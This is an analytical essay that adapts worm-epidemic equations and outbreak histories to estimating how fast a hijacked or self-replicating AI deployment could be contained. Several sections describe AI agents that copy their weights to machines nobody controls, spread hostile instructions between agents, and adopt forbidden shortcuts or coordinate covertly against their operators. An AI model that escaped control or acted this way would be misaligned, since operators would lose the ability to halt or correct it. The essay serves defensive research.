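# Using models of computer-worm outbreaks to estimate how fast a compromised AI deployment could be contained

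## What does it mean to contain a compromised AI deployment?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Each infected machine infects others, so the number of copies multiplies early in an outbreak. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) puts the number of machines infected by the Code Red worm in July 2001 at almost 360,000 in fourteen hours. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, decide what to do and then do it, often machine by machine, and these steps don't get faster just because the worm spreads faster.

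The equations that epidemiologists use for infectious disease describe a race between spread and containment, and security researchers have applied them to malicious software since 1991. AI systems can now spread in a similar way, since a model can copy itself to new machines and hostile instructions can pass from one AI agent to the next. The same equations might help estimate how long it would take to contain an AI system that someone has hijacked, or that is acting against the people who run it. Whether those estimates are usable depends on what is multiplying, who can stop it, and what counts as stopped.

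### Hosts, copies and sessions

A *host* is a machine that a worm can infect, usually because it has a *vulnerability*, a flaw in its software that lets a stranger run commands on it. A *patch* is an update that removes the flaw. Patching does not remove a worm that is already running, and a machine that has been cleaned but not patched can be infected again. A virus, unlike a worm, has to attach itself to an existing program or file to spread, according to the definition from IEEE, the engineers' professional society. Older literature does not always follow this distinction.

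*Model weights* are the numbers that a model acquires in training. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. An *AI copy* is a running instance of a model, with its weights, on a particular machine or cluster. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a similar and fairly strict definition of self-replication, in which the agent must put its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision, and the replica must work.

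An AI agent is a model that plans and then acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. An *agent session* is one continuing run of an agent with its own context, meaning the text it has read and written so far. Many sessions can share one set of weights. A *deployment* is everything an operator has in service together: the weights, the machines, the sessions, and the accounts and tools the sessions can reach.

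It matters whether one counts infected machines or copies of the AI. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm built around a language model and tested in an isolated virtual network. When the worm took over a machine with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs such models, it set up a local copy of the model there. Worm copies on weaker devices then relied on that model for their reasoning. Such a network could have far more infected machines than AI copies, and a defender would presumably want to first find the few machines running the model.

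### Where the analogy comes from

Fred Cohen made some of the first measurements of computer viruses. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes five trials on a shared Unix machine in November 1983, all with the administrators' consent. The attacker gained full rights over the system in under an hour every time, and in under thirty minutes on average. Cohen had expected the attacks to succeed, but not so quickly. He later measured how people shared programs and found that a few users accounted for most of the sharing, so protecting them would slow a virus greatly. On the evening of 2 November 1988, the program now called the Morris worm got loose on the Internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. It infected up to 6,000 of them within hours, according to *Computer Security* (GAO, 1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Eichin and Rochlis, whose team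 at MIT took the program apart, called it a virus in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989). Spafford, at Purdue, argued that it was a worm, and his term prevailed.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemiology to computer viruses in 1991. In their model, as White, Kephart and Chess (1995) summarise it in *Computer Viruses*, an infected machine has some chance each day of passing the virus on, and some chance that its owner finds and removes it. The virus may take hold if the first chance is larger than the second, and dies out if it is smaller. TheAI point where the two are equal is the epidemic threshold, and the follow-up paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), reported that many known viruses were below it. Even those above it spread slowly, because people swapped diskettes and software within small circles. Moore and colleagues later pointed out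 that these findings offer little reassurance about worms, which spread without human help and so infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than viruses, while clean-up proceeds at roughly the same rate. The mathematics still applies to worms, but its most reassuring result does not, which is a reason for some care in applying it to AI deployments.

The move to language-model agents began in 2024. *Agent Smith* (2024) reported simulations in which one doctored image spread exponentially through 256 chatting agents until it had reached all of them. When the image was planted in 1,024 of a million agents, almost all were compromised before the 32nd round of chat. The same year, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a piece of text that made AI email assistants reproduce it in the messages they wrote. They tested it in a closed setting on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees,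 and in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which gives these figures, cautions that the study showed such an attack can work, but nobody had observed it spreading through public email.

### Three kinds of incident

An AI deployment can be compromised because an outsider has hijacked the system, or because the system is acting against its operator with no outsider involved. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes these as two threat models, self-replicating agents that people release and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The definition of an incident used by NIST, the US standards institute, can cover both. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson,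 Rekhi and colleagues (2025) define an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or one that breaks the law, security policy or acceptable-use policy, although all their examples involve an attacker.

The cause of a compromise doesn't affect counting, but it does affect clean-up. If hostile text in a session's context caused the compromise, ending the session and deleting the text should fix it. If the cause lies in the model's weights, a new session may behave the same way.

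A more useful division, for estimating times, goes by where the misbehaving things run and who can stop them.

**In kind A, the misbehaving sessions run on the operator's own hardware.** The operator can in principle halt every one of them. The sessions in the recent incidents where OpenAI's agents coordinated over unauthorised message boards were of this kind, although some of their actions reached other organisations' systems. Such an incident can grow without the weights moving or changing. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, propose that one session finds a forbidden shortcut and others, which would rarely have thought of it, adopt it when it reaches them as somebody's established plan. They tested only parts of this account and did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak. They did find that in a widely available test setup for coding agents,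 two software containers that were supposed to be independent could pass data to each other over a default shared network. Operators may therefore not know which sessions are in contact, even on machines they own.

**Kind B: hostile instructions pass between agents that belong to many owners.** As in Morris II, text spreads between agents the way a worm spreads between hosts, and each owner can stop only their own agents. This could matter among AI trading agents that follow a few published designs and read the same news feeds, a population described in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The brokerage Robinhood alone reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. The paper also cites a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting their failures, so some owners may be unable to shut down even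 their own agents. Kind B has attracted the most explicit epidemic modelling so far. *AgentWorm* (2026) treats it as a disease that a cured agent can catch again, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures how many other agents each infected agent infects.

**Kind C: copies of the weights run on machines that no responsible party controls.** This kind is the closest to a classical worm and the one people most often compare to worms. Once an agent has left the infrastructure it started on and begun to replicate, its copies are scattered, nobody owns them, and there is "no single off switch" (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The paper also notes two obstacles for the most capable systems: the agent would have to exfiltrate or recreate the weights, and then find specialised hardware to run them on.

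An incident can change from one kind to another. If sessions of kind A copy the weights to outside machines, the operator can still halt everything on its own machines, but doing so no longer contains the incident.

### When the clock stops

Responders have three goals, which the NIST guidance calls contain, eradicate and recover. They want to stop the number of copies or sessions from growing, remove the existing ones, and undo what harm they can, including by restoring data and replacing stolen credentials. Recovery can take far longer than the other two. Nelson and colleagues say that organisations once usually finished response and recovery within a day or two, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

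Different tools serve the first two goals. Moore and colleagues use *treatment* for patching and disinfecting hosts, and *containment* for blocking traffic between infected and uninfected machines. They thought blocking was more promising because software can do it automatically and it need not run on every host, whereas people take days to write and test a patch. But blocking can interfere with removal. In 1988 many sites cut off email in response to the Morris worm, but the worm had other ways in, and the instructions for stopping it were sent by email. One early warning, posted at 3:34 a.m. with three correct steps, was delayed for twenty hours, probably because a major mail relay was offline.

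From here on, *containment time* means the time from the first compromise until the number of active copies or sessions falls below a stated number and stays there. It includes both stopping the spread and removing active copies or sessions, so it is broader than containment in Moore's sense, but it excludes recovery.

Containment time starts at the compromise rather than at its discovery, which gives a longer but more accurate figure. In Eichin and Rochlis's chronology, the Morris worm started at about 5 p.m., the first warning to a public mailing list went out at 2:28 the next morning, and the first fix followed at 5:58. Counting from the warning would leave out more than nine hours of growth. The early part of the span, from infection until a countermeasure takes effect, is called the *reaction time*. Moore and colleagues include in it detecting the attack, telling everyone taking part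 in the defence, and activating the countermeasure.

People tend not to state how many copies may remain when a deployment counts as contained, yet that number can change the estimated time by a factor of two or more. If growth has stopped and responders remove half of the remaining copies every day, going from 10,000 copies to 100 takes a little under a week. Going from 100 to one takes just as long, and probably longer in practice, because the remaining copies are the ones that were hard to find. Code Red shows the same long tail. Most hosts had closed the vulnerability after sixteen days, but thousands still had not after six weeks. These are counts of unpatched machines, not active infections, but the worm could have reinfected those machines. For the Morris worm, GAO reports that experts eradicated it at most sites within two days, and *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989)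 reports that it was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours. Neither source gives a time for the last copy.

Whether containment means removing every compromised copy or only most of them depends on what the remaining copies can still do. Below Kephart and White's threshold, copies are removed faster than they spread, so a few survivors will die out, and the outbreak can reasonably be counted as contained before the last one is gone. Above the threshold, a single survivor is enough to restart the outbreak. In 1988, staff at MIT's Statistics Center tried for some time to clear a worm from their machines, but the machines kept reinfecting one another.

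In kind A, the operator can reasonably require a threshold of zero and can check that it has been met. In kind C, nobody may be able to verify zero, so the threshold has to come from a judgement about how much damage a few copies could do. A single copy of a very capable model might do more damage than a thousand copies of an old worm. In kind B, a hostile message can remain in an assistant's stored mail with no session acting on it. The count of active sessions then stays at zero until an assistant retrieves the message and the spread resumes. An estimate therefore has to specify how long the count must stay below the threshold, because reaching it once doesn't show that the spread has ended.

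## How do the equations of worm spread work?

The equations divide the machines a worm could infect, called hosts, into a few groups, such as *susceptible* (vulnerable but not yet infected) and *infected*. They track the number of hosts in each group by giving the rate at which hosts move from one group to another. In the simplest version, nobody cleans up infected hosts, so hosts only move from susceptible to infected.

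### Spread with no clean-up

Let N be the number of vulnerable hosts and I the number infected. The contact rate, β, is the number of new infections that one infected host causes per hour while nearly every other host is still susceptible. As the outbreak grows, more of the worm's attempts land on hosts that already have it, and only the fraction 1 − I/N still produce anything new. So the number of infected hosts rises at the rate

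dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/β. Later the worm runs short of targets and growth slows to nothing. Rohloff and Başar, in *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, give the solution for an outbreak that starts with I₀ infected hosts, which in slightly rearranged form is

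I(t) = N / (1 + (N/I₀ − 1)e^(−βt))

This curve is S-shaped and reaches its halfway point at t = ln(N/I₀ − 1)/β. Because N is inside the logarithm, a tenfold larger population delays that point only a little if β stays the same.

For a worm that picks Internet addresses at random, β follows from two numbers. The older address system, IPv4, has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, so a random probe finds a vulnerable host with probability N/2³². A worm that sends p probes per second therefore has

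β = pN/2³² per second

Moore and colleagues modelled Code Red with N = 360,000 and p = 10. One probe in about 11,930 succeeds, so an infected host needs around 20 minutes to find its first victim. That makes β about 3.0 per hour and the doubling time about 14 minutes. Starting from one host, the worm reaches half the population after a little over four hours. It infects less than 1% of the hosts in the first two hours and forty minutes, and later goes from 10% to 90% in under an hour and a half. Anyone watching the share of infected machines would see almost no change for most of the time available to act.

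The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are not. Rohloff and Başar modelled the same worm with 350,000 hosts and 10,188 scans per hour, or about 2.8 per second, which gives a β of only 0.83 per hour and puts the halfway point at about 15 hours. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, plot the curve with a value of 1.8 per hour, which other researchers had fitted to observed scans. All of them use the same equation, yet the doubling time comes out at 14, 23 or 50 minutes. (The letter β also changes its meaning from paper to paper. Rohloff and Başar use it for the scan rate, and Zou and colleagues for the rate per pair of hosts, so nobody should copy a β from one paper into another's formula.)

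### Adding clean-up

Suppose now that defenders clean, block or shut down a constant share γ of the infected hosts per unit of time, and that a cleaned host can catch the worm again. The equation gains one term:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Early on, when I/N is close to zero, this reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I, so the growth rate is r = β − γ. With a constant removal rate, a host stays infected for 1/γ on average and infects β/γ others in that time, so the reproduction number is R = β/γ. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) explains that the outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Kephart and White applied this epidemic threshold to computer viruses.

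The number of infected hosts falls when the removal half-life, ln 2/γ, is shorter than the worm's doubling time without removal. For Moore's version of Code Red, defenders would have to remove half of all infected hosts every 14 minutes. Removing half every hour, which would be a remarkable effort, would only raise the doubling time from 14 minutes to 18.

Below the threshold, the time needed to go from I₁ infected hosts down to I₂ is

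t = ln(I₁/I₂)/(γ − β)

If spread has stopped completely, β is zero and the number of copies halves once per removal half-life. If copies are still spreading but R is below 1, the outbreak will still end, but it will take longer, possibly much longer. The clean-up from 10,000 copies to 100 that took just under a week with no new infections takes just over thirteen days if R is still 0.5.

Above the threshold, the result depends on whether cleaned hosts can catch the worm again. If they can, the count settles where new infections balance removals. Setting dI/dt to zero gives an *endemic level* of

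I/N = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R

White and colleagues simulated 100 machines with a virus whose birth rate was five times its death rate. The formula predicts that the number of infected machines will level off at about 80.

If cleaning also makes a host immune, the worm eventually runs out of targets. Let S be the number of susceptible hosts and C the number cleaned. Susceptible hosts become infected at the rate βIS/N, while defenders clean infected ones at the rate γI. Dividing one rate by the other removes both I and time, and leaves dS/dC = −R·S/N, so S = N·exp(−RC/N). At the end no host is infected, which means that every host that ever caught the worm has also been through clean-up. If z is the share of hosts ever infected, then C = zN and S = (1 − z)N, and so

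1 − z = exp(−Rz)

This is the *final-size equation*. There is no simple formula for z, but a computer can solve for it at once. The share of hosts infected at any one moment peaks at 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R.

| R | Endemic level, if cleaned hosts can be reinfected | Share ever infected, if they cannot | Largest share infected at once, if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
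| 1.1 | 9% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 30% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 48% |

Zou and colleagues argue that the reinfection model fits a single worm poorly, because people who clean a machine usually patch it too. But they also note that a machine infected with Code Red became susceptible again if its owner only rebooted it. The right model depends on what defenders do to each host, and a real outbreak probably includes some hosts that are patched and some that are only rebooted.

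The same threshold determines how much advance patching is enough to prevent a major outbreak. In *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003) state that there is no major outbreak if the initial number of susceptible hosts is below a critical value. In the notation used here, that value is N/R, so owners have to patch at least 1 − 1/R of the hosts beforehand, which is half of them for R = 2 and 80% for R = 5.

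### Why R gives no speed

R is the average number of new infections each infected host causes, whether they take a minute or a year, so it has no unit of time. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, by Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, analyzes a fixed limit on the number of scans each host can send. If every Code Red host sent at most 11,930 scans before someone stopped it, each would find at most one new victim on average, and the worm would be sure to die out eventually. The limit has the same effect on R however fast the host scans. A host would reach it in 20 minutes at ten scans per second, or in more than eight days at one scan per minute.

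To get from R to a speed, one needs the *generation interval*, the time between a host's infection and the moment it infects another. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025) gives the general relation, which for an outbreak that has been growing steadily is

1/R = ∫ w(s)e^(−rs) ds

where w(s) describes how the generation intervals are spread out over possible lengths s. If every interval has the same length T, this becomes R = e^(rT), or

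r = ln R/T

*Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* (2026) uses this version for two mosquito-borne viruses. Real intervals vary, and the variation affects the growth rate r. If the intervals follow a gamma distribution, a family of bell-like and skewed curves, the formula in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* can be written as r = (a/T)(R^(1/a) − 1), where T is the mean interval and a larger a means less variation. When a is very large, r is close to ln R/T. When a is 1, the intervals vary as they do under constant β and γ, T equals 1/γ, and the formula gives r = β − γ.

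The two cases can give very different growth rates. With R = 2 and a mean interval of one hour, infections double in an hour if all intervals are equal and in 42 minutes if a is 1. With R = 10, they double in 18 minutes and under 5 minutes, respectively. For a given R and mean interval, ln R/T is the slowest growth possible, because short intervals speed an outbreak up more than long ones slow it down. It is a fair rough estimate when R is small, but it can greatly underestimate the growth of a fast outbreak.

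### Luck at the start

The equations so far describe averages, and an outbreak that starts with one host can differ greatly from the average. Even when R is above 1, the first host may be cleaned before it infects another.

Under constant rates the chance of this is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that the whole line of infections from one host dies out. The next thing to happen to that host is either removal, with probability γ/(β + γ), or a new infection, with probability β/(β + γ). After a new infection there are two hosts, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

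q = γ/(β + γ) + q²·β/(β + γ)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = γ/β. When R is above 1, the second solution applies, so q = 1/R. With R = 2, a single infection dies out half the time, but the chance that ten separate infections all die out is less than one in a thousand. The same odds apply to copies that survive a clean-up if R returns to 2.

The chance that an outbreak dies out is 1/R if infected hosts are removed at a constant rate. Many hosts are then removed almost immediately and infect no others. In the model of Sellke and colleagues, every host uses its whole scan budget, so fewer hosts fail to infect any others. For R = 2, this lowers the chance of dying out from 50% to about 20%.

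Outbreaks that survive still take off at different times. Rohloff and Başar ran random simulations of Code Red and found nearly the same S-curve each time, but shifted in time, sometimes by hours. When they started with half of the hosts already infected, the differences almost disappeared. Their formulas imply that, with one initial host and no removal, the time to reach half the population has a standard deviation of about 1.3/β. That is 25 minutes with Moore's contact rate and about an hour and a half with their own. The wait for the first new infection accounts for about 60% of the variance.

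Moore and colleagues saw the same effect in 100 simulations. After four hours the worm had infected 55% of hosts on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile. The formula gives 33% for one initial host and would give about 55% for two or three. They judged defences by the 95th percentile because a system built for the average outbreak would fail regularly. Zou and colleagues (2002), by contrast, found that 100 simulated outbreaks never differed by more than 0.227% of the population, and concluded that worm growth is almost deterministic. But they began with ten infected hosts, and in the early phase each worm copy attacked at fixed intervals and nearly always hit a susceptible machine. That setup removes most of the random variation, so the wider range found by Moore and colleagues is the better guide for an incident that starts with one compromised machine.

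### When hosts can reach only some of the others

Code Red could try any address on the Internet. Diskette viruses could not, so Kephart and White placed their machines on a network. Suppose each machine has k links on average and the infection crosses each link at rate b. Then the contact rate is β = bk, and the threshold condition R = 1 becomes

b/γ = 1/k

Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues say in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008) that this works well if machines have roughly similar numbers of links, but that in many real networks a few hubs have very many links and most machines have few. For those networks they derive a general threshold of 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every linked pair of machines and a 0 for every other pair. Roughly, λ is the factor by which the number of paths through the network grows with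 each extra step.

Using the average number of links can make the threshold look much too high. In a network where one server is linked to 100 machines that have no other links, the average is about 2, so Kephart and White's formula puts the threshold at about 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is 10, so the better formula puts it at 0.1. An infection that crosses each link at a fifth of the removal rate is below the first threshold but above the second. It can persist because the machines keep reinfecting the server, which then infects them again.

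In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold in a model of the extreme case, where the number of links per machine varies without limit, so even a weak infection can persist. Any finite network has a threshold, though it may be very low. R is also awkward to use here because, as *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* points out, it could differ for every machine.

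The structure of a network can also slow an outbreak. If machines mostly contact their neighbours, those in the middle of an infected cluster have no uninfected machines left to reach, and the cluster grows only at its edge. White and colleagues found that spread can then be roughly linear instead of exponential. An average contact rate is not enough to distinguish the two, so estimating containment time requires at least a rough map of which machines can reach each other.

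### Patching and congestion

The basic model also leaves out two things that happened during Code Red. Owners patched machines that the worm had not yet reached, and the flood of probes overloaded some routers, which slowed the worm itself. The *two-factor model* of Zou and colleagues (2002) adds both. Let J be the number of hosts infected so far, including those since cleaned, and Q the number patched before the worm got to them. With β as the contact rate, their equations become

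dI/dt = β(t)·I·S/N − γI

dQ/dt = μ·S·J/N

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

The middle equation models patching as a second epidemic. Few people patch at first, more do so as news of the worm spreads, and the rate drops again when few unpatched machines remain. The constant μ sets how fast patching spreads. In the last equation, β₀ is the initial contact rate and η sets how strongly congestion reduces it. Zou and colleagues chose η = 3, so the contact rate falls to about half its initial value when 20% of all hosts are infected, and to an eighth when half are.

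In the two-factor model, with N = 1,000,000, β₀ = 0.8, γ = 0.05 and μ = 0.06 per unit of time, the number of infected hosts peaks at t = 29 and then declines. The peak comes when β(t)S/N falls to γ, the same condition as in the basic model. The simple S-curve never declines, but observers saw Code Red's probes drop off in the last hours of 19 July. Researchers using the simple equation concluded that the worm had infected almost every susceptible server online by 19:00 UTC, while the two-factor model puts the share at roughly 60%.

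Zou and colleagues chose γ, μ, β₀ and η to make the curve match the Code Red data, and with that many adjustable parameters, the better fit is not surprising. Patching and congestion both flatten the curve, so the fit does not establish how much each contributed. They acknowledge that nobody yet had a way to determine such parameters before an outbreak. It seems safe to say that the basic model overestimates how many hosts a worm will reach if defenders patch and the network clogs, though it does reasonably well in the early phase, when there is little patching or congestion.

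### What the equations assume

The basic equations rest on five assumptions, and the extensions above relax only some of them.

1. **Hosts are identical.** One β and one γ stand for fast and slow machines, and for attentive and careless owners. The equations also treat the number of hosts as a smooth quantity, which is reasonable for thousands of infected machines and poor for three.

2. **Mixing is random.** Every infected host is equally likely to reach every susceptible one. Moore and colleagues thought that a worm with a preference for nearby addresses could still be modelled by scaling β up, but no scaling will reproduce the roughly linear growth of an infection confined to small circles.

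3. **Rates are constant.** A host starts infecting others the moment it catches the worm, and defenders remove the same share of infected hosts per hour from the beginning. In practice γ is close to zero until somebody notices the outbreak.

4. **The pool is fixed.** N is the number of vulnerable hosts at the start, and no new ones appear. The two-factor model lets the pool shrink through patching, but it has no way for the pool to grow, for instance because the worm acquires a second method of attack.

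5. **The worm has no purpose.** It probes in the same way whatever defenders do. Code Red did stop spreading at midnight UTC, but only because its author had written that limit into the code, and Zou and colleagues note that one could have predicted the stop only by reading the code. Nothing in β or γ represents a program that waits, hides, or picks new targets once defenders start to block it.

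## How did real worm outbreaks grow, and how long did clean-up take?

Code Red is a good first test of these equations because, when it broke out, researchers were already recording traffic to an unused block containing about one in every 256 Internet addresses. Nobody has much reason to contact unused addresses, so a sudden rise in probes to them is a sign of a worm. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown used these records to count 359,104 hosts infected on 19 July 2001.

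An earlier version of the worm had appeared a week before and hardly spread, because every copy worked through the same fixed lists of addresses and new copies mostly probed machines that older copies had already tried. The version of 19 July was almost the same program, except that each copy generated its own random addresses. An estimate of β from the first version would have been badly wrong for the second.

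### How fast did Code Red double?

The simulation parameters in the previous section imply a doubling time of 14 minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, give 37 minutes without a derivation. This is odd because several of them had already published figures that imply faster growth. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the S-curve to the probes reaching one site and got a contact rate of 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. Zou and colleagues also plotted this rate. Moore, Shannon and Brown matched their own counts with a rate of 1.6 per hour, which gives 26 minutes.

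Two other observations help to choose between the candidates: the time the worm took to reach half of its hosts, and the peak rate of new infections, which the basic equation puts at βN/4. For 360,000 hosts and a single starting host it gives the following:

| Source of the rate | β per hour | Doubling time | Time to half the hosts | Peak new infections per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation parameters | 3.0 | 14 min | 4.2 hours | 4,500 |
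| Fit by Staniford and colleagues | 1.8 | 23 min | 7.1 hours | 2,700 |
| Fit in the Code Red study | 1.6 | 26 min | 8.0 hours | 2,400 |
| Slammer article | 1.1 | 37 min | 11.4 hours | 1,700 |

The outbreak began at about 10:00 UTC, and the two fitted curves reach their halfway points six to seven hours later, at 16:00 and 16:54. New infections peaked at just over 2,000 per minute, although the record has a gap around that moment and the true peak may have been somewhat higher. A doubling time of 37 minutes is too long to fit either the halfway times or the peak rate, unless the worm started from several hundred hosts, and 14 minutes is too short to fit either. The actual doubling time was probably about 25 minutes.

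So a calculation from the worm's scanning speed and the number of vulnerable hosts was wrong by nearly a factor of two. Using the measured probe rate makes the error larger. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes per second, slightly more than the simulations assumed, which would shorten the predicted doubling time to under 13 minutes. At that probe rate, a β of 1.6 implies that only about 174,000 vulnerable hosts were within reach at any one time, roughly half of the day's total. This is plausible because in August the number of active infections rose each morning at around eight and fell in the evening, which suggests that many victims were office computers whose users switched them off at night. Lost probes and overloaded networks may also account for some of the gap.

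Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July and started again on 1 August with the same code, but the β that Staniford and colleagues fitted fell from 1.8 to 0.7 (a doubling time of about an hour). They inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in between. Taken literally, the drop means that about 60% of the targets had gone. However, a direct survey found that owners had patched only 32% by then, and the worm still reached about 275,000 addresses on 1 August, 23% fewer than in July. These three percentages measure slightly different things, but they are too far apart to treat the change in β as a measure of patching.

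A good fit after the event therefore shows that the S-curve has the right shape, but not that anyone could have supplied the right values beforehand, because N, the starting time and the effective scan rate were all estimated from the outbreak itself. Code Red grew exponentially from about 11:00 to 16:30, so an hour or two of early counts from the unused addresses would have given a usable doubling time even with N unknown. Those counts would not have been enough to predict when growth would end.

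### Slammer and the limits of bandwidth

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. It spread more than a hundred times faster than Code Red, although both worms picked addresses to attack at random.

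Slammer spread faster than Code Red because of how it sent its probes. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could infect a machine, so it spent most of its time waiting. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected host could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, this averaged about 4,000 probes per second.

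With 4,000 probes per second and 75,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula for β gives a doubling time of ten seconds, close to the observed 8.5. It would match the observed time if there were about 88,000 hosts, and Moore and colleagues do say that 75,000 is a minimum, because a fault in the worm's random number generator hid some infected machines from their monitors. However, the probe rate of 4,000 was measured during the outbreak, so the formula did not predict the doubling time in advance. A forecaster who knew only that an infected machine with a fast connection could in principle send 30,000 probes per second would have expected a doubling time of little more than a second.

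The exponential phase was also very short. After about three minutes the worm was sending 55 million probes per second across the Internet, and it could not go much faster because the networks were full. At the early rate per host, about 14,000 hosts, less than a fifth of the number eventually infected, could have sent that many probes. By the basic equation, without congestion the worm would have spread from one host to 90% of that final number in under three minutes.

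Slammer ran out of bandwidth before it ran out of hosts, and AI copies that need scarce hardware could run out of that first. An early growth rate is therefore a poor guide to spread once the resource behind it runs short. Slammer also shows that people can respond too late even when conditions for blocking are close to ideal. Its packets were easy to recognise and used a port that little else depended on, and many sites blocked them within an hour. This relieved the networks, but almost every vulnerable host had been infected long before.

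### WannaCry and why outbreaks stop

WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted its victims' data, contained an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti, who work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage. They estimate that a worst-case version of WannaCry or of NotPetya, another destructive 2017 worm, could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

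Values of β and γ measured in the first few hours would not have predicted a halt at seven hours. Code Red's midnight stop was similar, except that its author had intended it. Slammer stopped growing because it had congested the networks and used up most of its targets. None of these three outbreaks stopped growing because people cleaned machines faster than the worm could infect them. An estimate for an AI deployment should probably give a lucky stop of this kind its own probability, because averaging it into the removal rate would make ordinary clean-up look much faster than it is.

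### Patching after Code Red

Growth ended within a day in all three outbreaks, but clean-up continued far longer. Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 randomly chosen computers that Code Red had infected, to see whether their owners had installed the patch.

In the last week of July the number of patched machines rose by an average of 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. If this means 1.5 percentage points, owners were patching about 2% of the remaining machines each day, which gives unpatched machines a half-life of about five weeks. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. Most hosts had the patch after sixteen days, which would be 4 August if counted from the outbreak, so the share must have passed one half within about four days of the worm's return. During those days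 the half-life was about nine days, which means the removal rate had roughly quadrupled because owners could now see the danger.

If the hosts that answered the survey were typical, a patched share of 64% means about 130,000 of the July victims were still vulnerable. The "thousands" that Moore and colleagues mention for the sixth week therefore looks like an understatement.

Some groups of owners patched much faster than others. By 14 August owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. They had patched 81% of infected machines with .edu addresses, which mostly belong to American universities, and 51% of those with .net addresses, which include many home connections. Some Internet providers blocked the worm's traffic and quickly told customers that their machines were spreading it. On 19 July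 many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

### Conficker and the takedown that left the machines infected

The longest record of clean-up comes from Conficker, a worm first detected in November 2008. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and later through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Infected machines formed a *botnet*, a network of computers that an attacker can control remotely. Every day each machine tried to contact 250 newly generated domain names, and the attackers could send new orders by registering just one.

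In early 2009 Microsoft, the domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed a working group to register or block all of those names before the attackers could use them. Registering the names let defenders *sinkhole* the botnet, meaning that infected machines contacted the defenders' servers instead of the attackers'. The group made two mistakes in March, which let the attackers update some machines to a version that generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly from machine to machine. Defenders still cut most of the botnet off from the attackers, who eventually abandoned it.

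*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records to track Conficker infections in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. In most countries infections kept rising until around the end of 2010, some two years after the patch, because the worm could spread without commands from its operators. They then fell at a median rate of 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, a half-life of about 77 weeks. The decline ranged from 23% a year in the slowest countries to over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

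By the definition of containment time used here, Conficker took more than six years to contain for any threshold under about a million. If containment meant only that the attackers had lost control, it took months. The difference matters a great deal for stolen or escaped AI copies (kind C), because a copy that plans for itself may lose little when it loses contact with whoever released it. With ordinary botnets, a takedown doesn't always settle who controls the botnet. Asghari and colleagues describe the attempt to sinkhole GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet, as a tug of war between attackers and defenders.

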